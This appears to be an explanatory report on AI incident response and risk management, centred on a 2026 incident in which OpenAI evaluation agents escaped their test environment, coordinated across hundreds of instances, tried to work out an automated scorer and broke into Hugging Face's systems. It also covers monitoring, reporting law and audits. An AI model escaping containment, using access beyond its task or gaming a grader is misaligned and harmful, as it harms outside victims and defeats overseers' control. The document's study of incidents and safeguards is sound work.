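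A severity rating is useful only if it leads to action. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Pausing is a sensible default when it costs much less than letting a real incident continue. In a hypothetical case where a pause costs $50,000 and a continuing incident costs $5 million, pausing is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. Even if 95 out of 100 alerts were false, pausing for all of them would cost $5 million and prevent $25 million of harm.

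Containment stops the harm from spreading. For example, the company could withdraw the coding agent's permission to delete anything. Staff should save the logs before they repair the system, because a repair can destroy evidence.

The investigators next look for the root cause and assess the incident's scope and impact. The root cause has to explain why the agent made the mistake. The agent may have had an employee's password when it needed only its own, its training may have rewarded finished tasks regardless of permission, and perhaps nobody had tested it on a live database. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

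OpenAI also checks whether the law requires an outside report and whether a voluntary notice is advisable. According to its summary, reports use information from the investigation and the repair. Under a 72-hour deadline, a company may have to report an incident before it knows the cause.

Finally, OpenAI says it addresses root causes with longer-term solutions and may hold a retrospective "if needed". A retrospective should be the default after a severe incident because the company has to correct its own predictions. In the example, staff would add the scenario to the risk register, test whether the next version of the agent respects permissions, and require human approval for deletions.

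### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident tested this whole process. It began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had made its models less likely to refuse cyber requests and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, because it wanted to estimate the most the models could do.

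Agents left OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI had assumed the environment was isolated because the models had no direct internet access. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concedes that this restriction was insufficient, because the models could still reach other internal systems.

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

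| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that an agent has internet access it should not have |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an internal service to fail; OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes its cyber evaluations |
| From 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluation |
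| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A team had seen disallowed internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' behavior was. They repaired the service without learning why the agents had behaved that way, and unintentionally erased messages the agents had left for each other.

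OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. According to its technical report, agent behavior does not always fit neatly into either category. A security engineer who sees an overloaded server may have no reason to call an alignment researcher unless the plan requires both to respond to unexplained agent behavior.

Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies' teams made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A victim with weaker defenses might have suffered much more harm before OpenAI's alert on 19 July.

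### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

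The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. In August, OpenAI added that most of them already had the correct answers but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Companies that report honestly within days can still be wrong about the cause, so they need to correct their early reports later.

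The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove nonpublic information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

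The report's scope excluded the warning signs in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so the report is good evidence of what the agents did in July but contains very little about how well the company responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy organization, told Mission Local that it was still unknown what OpenAI knew and when.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the unreleased model behind most of the attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also paused some training, and the incident influenced its later decisions about Astra. For future incidents, it announced changes to both its monitoring and its response plan:

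- Software must monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- Severity levels will define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents.
- The plan will name the teams that must respond, and the people who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.
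- New tools will let responders stop evaluations across the company by type of task, model or agent.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had used its knowledge of this incident to make its monitors better at detecting similar behavior, and they might still miss a different kind of misbehavior.

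OpenAI also based a test on the incident, which measures how often models attack systems outside their task. In early results, giving a model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce these attacks more than a hundredfold. In August the new response rules and shutdown tools were still partly in development, so the announcement is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of how it would handle the next incident.

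### Evaluations need their own risk assessment

OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure a danger, but it harmed another company. Tests of dangerous abilities combine a capable model with fewer safeguards, so they can be riskier than ordinary use. A company should assess the risk of such a test before running it, much as it would before releasing a model.

Some of the missing safeguards, such as refusals, would have interfered with the measurement. Monitoring the models' reasoning and actions would not have lowered their scores, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on this evaluation.

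The tasks themselves added to the risk. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or given the models a safe way to report that a task was impossible. It is now expanding training that rewards models for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

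The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its environment, the chance that at least one leaves is about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). In July the agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's success could help many others.

A risk assessment for an evaluation could answer these questions:

- If the isolation failed, what could the model do, and whom outside the company could it harm?
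- Which safeguards have to be off for the measurement, and which can stay on?
- Has anyone attacked the environment using a model as capable as the one in the test?
- How would staff notice a failure, and how quickly could they stop every run?
- Who would notify a victim?

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling it one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state still has to prove its claims, but OpenAI's own account of the signs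 in May makes it harder to call the attack a complete surprise.

### What companies must report

The table compares the three main sets of reporting rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | EU code of practice | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that signed the code, for their most advanced models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
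| What | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement if a threat is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
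| Deadline | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours |
| Status | In effect for companies that signed | In force | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They then submit updates and a final report.

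Counsel Stack reproduces California's 15-day reporting rule from the statute, and an analysis by the California Legislature describes the state's 24-hour rule. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's 72-hour limit and dates the final version of the law to 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even without proof.

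The state deadlines apply only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

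Arnold and Llerena thought that the Hugging Face incident might fit parts of this last category but doubted that it fit all of it. An official from California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore voluntary, at least as far as California was concerned.

The definition is partly circular. A company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether catastrophe has become more likely, until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

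Even if an event qualified, the deadline would depend on the date of discovery. The next table applies the two states' time limits to three possible dates in the Hugging Face case.

| Possible date of discovery | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May, by which time a team had seen disallowed internet access | 3 June | 15 June |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | 8 July | 20 July |
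| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would meet both limits if discovery was on 20 July, but neither if it was on one of the earlier dates. A report by 8 July would have reached the authorities three days before the main attack. To meet an early deadline, a company needs internal rules for passing worrying observations to someone who can recognize them as an incident.

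The required reports are brief. In New York, a report must give the date, why the incident qualifies for reporting, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A company could comply without explaining what caused the incident or what it changed in response.

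California also receives information that does not depend on an incident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a dangerous testing practice before anyone gets hurt, if the company has assessed it.

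### How disclosure varied

Where reporting is voluntary, companies decide what to disclose and when. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach two days after its own security alert. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterward, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations had been set up incorrectly and dated back to April. The victims and the public could therefore have waited more than three months to learn of the earliest breach. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches later, so this doesn't prove that it withheld the information for that long. A useful disclosure gives the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice to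 the victim, so that readers can tell slow detection from slow reporting.

OpenAI was not as open about every case as it was about Hugging Face. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. Public incident databases rely mostly on news reports, so they would not have included this one until journalists found it.

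### Designing a reporting system

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few systems do both. If a regulator fines companies for mistakes they report voluntarily, the companies will stop reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems.

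A voluntary reporting system can collect candid accounts, but a company that discloses a lot may face more criticism than one that says nothing. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report. A mandatory system applies to everyone, but it may collect hardly any reports if its threshold is as high as California's. Requiring companies to report serious events and letting them report smaller ones voluntarily would avoid some of these problems.

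Confidential reports can contain more detail than public ones. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and information that attackers could use, but it also keeps other companies from learning about a fault in software they share. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, inform the public. They also suggest that companies could combine reports or remove names. Combined or anonymous reports would be useful for studying common failures, but not for telling a victim who broke into its systems.

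The system's designers also have to decide whether to include near misses. Suppose a fault causes harm in 1 out of 100 cases and the rest are near misses. If companies report only harm, regulators will on average receive the first report after 100 cases. If companies also report a fifth of the near misses, the first report will arrive after about five cases on average. But someone would then have to read about 208 reports for every 1,000 cases instead of 10. Short notices for near misses and full investigations for the worst cases would keep the work manageable.

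Arnold and Llerena propose a similar compromise on timing, in which a company could send a simple notice while it is still containing an incident and provide the details later. Regulators would also need the power to demand missing information. If only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, the law should set minimum requirements for the assessment. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting by doing a careless assessment or none at all.

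Who can report also matters. Wei and Heim note that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, who see different problems. New York's new office must accept reports from the public as well as developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Outside reports would be valuable in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim disclosed the breach before the developer knew it was responsible.

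The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency office to send the legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. The threshold for a critical safety incident is so high that a short list would not prove that AI companies had a safe year.

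## Checking whether a company's risk management works

An assessor can ask whether a company's written policy is sound, whether the company follows it, and whether it reduces harm. A company's staff could ignore a good policy or follow a poor one exactly. Outsiders know most about the policies, because companies publish them. They know much less about what companies do in practice, and very little about how much harm the policies prevent.

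| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Is the written policy sound? | Comparison with risk management in other industries | Published scores for 12 companies |
| Does the company follow it? | Internal records, interviews and audits | A few outside reviews, and companies' own admissions |
| Does it reduce harm? | Harm under the policy compared with harm without it | Little beyond tests of individual safeguards |

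### Grading the written policies

The most detailed scores come from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The researchers combine these grades into a weighted score for each of four areas, then average the four.

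| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Total | 34% | 33% | 18% |

Anthropic's total is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49)/4, or about 34%, the highest of the 12. If risk analysis and evaluation counted double, OpenAI would lead with about 32.2% to Anthropic's 31.6%. The order of the top two therefore depends on the weights, but Cohere, which came last with 8%, would score poorly under any reasonable weighting.

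All 12 companies share some gaps. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk missing from its list, or on setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attacks may succeed. All scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would still score only 54%, although that is three times the median.

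SaferAI scores companies against what it would expect of an industry with decades of practice, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that a company manages a third of its risks. A policy also earns credit for containing a commitment, even if the commitment is badly designed. For example, a company could score well for having capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

The graders' independence matters too. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind all 780 grades, so readers can check whether SaferAI graded G42 generously.

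Broader ratings can rank companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their policies, such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind objected that an earlier round of SaferAI scores, published in July 2025, left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

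The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit, also looks beyond companies' policies. Its July 2025 edition, published the same day as SaferAI's scores, likewise found that the major companies managed risk poorly or only adequately. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+. The index uses SaferAI's ratings in its section on safety frameworks, so the two are not fully independent.

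Because SaferAI grades documents, a company may do more or less than its score suggests. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Scores also go out of date. SaferAI gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy 50% for its commitment to stop development if safeguards fell short, but Anthropic weakened that commitment nine months later in version 3.0.

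### Whether the company follows its policy

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because it is easier to prove that a company missed a deadline than that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

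In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". An assessor can check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but whether the report made a "strong argument" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time.

A company's own records can also reveal unintended failures. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its safety filters for eleven months. As a result, it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone who read only the company's policy during those months would have thought the protection was complete.

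Internal auditors check whether staff follow the company's rules. They normally report to the board so that the managers they check cannot suppress their findings. Seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for internal audit.

Suppose a company changes its filters 400 times in a year and must test each change, but staff skip the test for 20 of them. An auditor who examines 40 of the changes at random has an almost 90% chance of finding at least one skipped test. The auditor would not find a route to the model that never had a filter, because there would be no filter change to sample. To find one, someone would have to list every route and send known dangerous requests through each.

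Some companies also ask their own staff to criticize important safety documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned Anthropic models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by two employees and another by METR. Publishing an internal review lets readers see what colleagues questioned, but internal reviewers still depend on the company for their jobs.

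### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators need access to the relevant models and records, enough time, people who understand the subject, and freedom to publish what they find. Companies control most of these. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR in September 2026 that transparency was "quite poor overall".

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra's biological capabilities before release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

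Evaluators who have little time may have to use existing tests instead of writing new ones, and they can't easily repeat a surprising result. A company that wants useful findings should therefore include the evaluation in its launch schedule and postpone the launch if evaluators receive the model late, so that delays in training don't shorten the evaluation.

It is harder for evaluators to be independent because they rely on the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models from them gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research center with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

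These disclosures don't show that METR softened any conclusion. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organizations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. A practical remedy is to keep anyone with a close tie out of the final judgment and have a second organization check the most important conclusions.

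Evaluators also have to protect what companies show them. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A company that shares secrets with an outside group relies on that group's security. This gives the company a legitimate reason to limit access, though it can also use security as an excuse.

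### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews show that a reviewer with access can improve a company's argument even if the company never accepts the reviewer's main criticism. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the company's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR issued the review in two versions and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines anticipated in the second.

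METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report separately. In the first review, on misalignment, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its method. It published the second, on automated research, on 5 November, together with the results of a much deeper investigation.

For that investigation, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. An assessor with only the interviews might have greatly overestimated AI's effect on the company's progress.

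An assessor with only public information might have underestimated the acceleration in AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites the analyst Peter Wildeford's argument that the acceleration is visible only when the data include unreleased models. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took the findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as the company later said.

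However, Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help others move faster, which would increase the risk.

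That is a reasonable argument for keeping the material from the public, but a second evaluator could still see it in confidence. Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Every redacted report should include such a statement from the evaluator.

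### Companies testing each other

Rival developers have the expertise and computing power that many outside groups lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published results in August.

When OpenAI tested whether models invent facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

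Such an exchange can reveal a weakness that a company's own tests miss, because each company designs its tests around the failures it already knows. But the results may favor the company that wrote the test, since its models may have improved through repeated use of it. Rivals have a motive to find faults in each other's models, and perhaps also to go easy if they expect the same in return. The exercise examined the companies' models but not their records or decisions, so it could not establish whether either company followed its policy.

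### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. A critical report could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps promote. Neither company addressed this potential conflict of interest in its announcement.

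METR was a more independent choice. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and broadly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

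Some security specialists welcomed the arrangement, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the teams of examiners inside large banks. Six people can still investigate a few important decisions well, provided they choose which ones, but their access would be much less useful if Anthropic steered them toward its best work.

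Anthropic can also end the arrangement, because no law requires it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. The EU recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

If audits were compulsory, companies couldn't choose whether to be checked, but an annual audit could come months after a risky release. Auditors would also need specific standards to compare the records with. If a policy requires only "sufficient" safeguards, an auditor can confirm that a meeting took place and that someone signed the decision, but not that the decision was right.

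### Whether the policies reduce harm

The best available evidence on harm comes from attacks on individual safeguards. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Fixing them should make the monitoring harder to evade, but nobody knows how many incidents this will prevent.

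Comparing incident rates between companies with and without a strong policy would take too long. Suppose a strong policy halves the yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 company-years under each kind of policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With six companies in each group, that would take about 33 years. The companies would also differ in other ways, such as how capable their models were and how openly they reported incidents.

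Assessors can learn more quickly by checking a company's predictions. If a company estimates that its filter misses 0.5% of dangerous requests, an outside team can measure the actual rate. If the company's estimates are repeatedly too optimistic, its method is probably flawed, even if no disaster has followed.

### Whether an imperfect policy is better than none

Critics disagree about whether policies with so many gaps are a useful start or a source of false confidence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer take the second view in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They examined policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much residual risk was acceptable or described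 a process for producing probabilities.

They argue that the companies guard against the dangers they can name and assume the rest are small. A company should also estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it, or cannot protect against it. If each failure had an independent 10% chance of occurring, at least one would occur 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). In their view, mature industries assume that they have missed something important and plan for it.

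Collman and colleagues give the example of persuasion. Anthropic said it did not understand the danger of persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments, but it also promised to show that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues object that not understanding a risk is no evidence that the risk is small.

Holden Karnofsky argued in his 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that companies should adopt rough if-then rules early, learn from using them, and let the better ones shape later regulation. If companies waited for a mature science of risk, he argued, they could have no rules in place when dangerous models arrived. He has since joined Anthropic and co-wrote its pilot risk report, so he has an interest in the success of this approach.

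Some evidence supports his view. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". Meta later revised its policy and overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores. Anthropic's written arguments also gave METR something specific to criticize, which a general promise to be careful would not have.

But policies can also get weaker over time. SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped an early promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it later abandoned the pause pledge itself. Learning from experience also works only if the early mistakes are survivable, which is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that flatters its users but not for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

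The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can keep revising its policy and still publish its best estimate of the remaining risk. Such estimates would be rough, since experts disagree widely about the inputs. But a board would learn more from a range of 0.1% to 5% than from the word "low", and the company would see which uncertainty it most needed to reduce.

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches and helped draft its *Preparedness Framework*, came to doubt that the company was learning safely. He resigned after three and a half years and criticized the company in The Atlantic in October 2026. He objected to its "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems and strengthens safeguards as problems emerge, and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time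 for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson thinks the problem is more fundamental than specific rules or laws. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face breach and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

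An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. But most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its agents had done something wrong, as Robinson describes. Robinson's account is one person's judgment, but few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI published with what it did. An assessor could test both claims by counting how often safety concerns delayed a launch before an incident, and how often only afterward.

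### Questions the records should answer

An assessor with access to a company's records should be able to answer these questions:

- For each serious risk, who is responsible, and when did that person last review it?
- Did the company set its thresholds and pass marks before it saw the results?
- Which required tests did staff skip or shorten, and who approved this?
- Has anyone attacked all the safeguards together, and does every route to the model have them?
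- What did outside evaluators ask for and not receive, and what did the company remove from their reports?
- When did a safety concern last delay a launch or stop a training run, and had an incident already happened?
- Which of the company's predictions about risk turned out to be wrong, and what did it change as a result?
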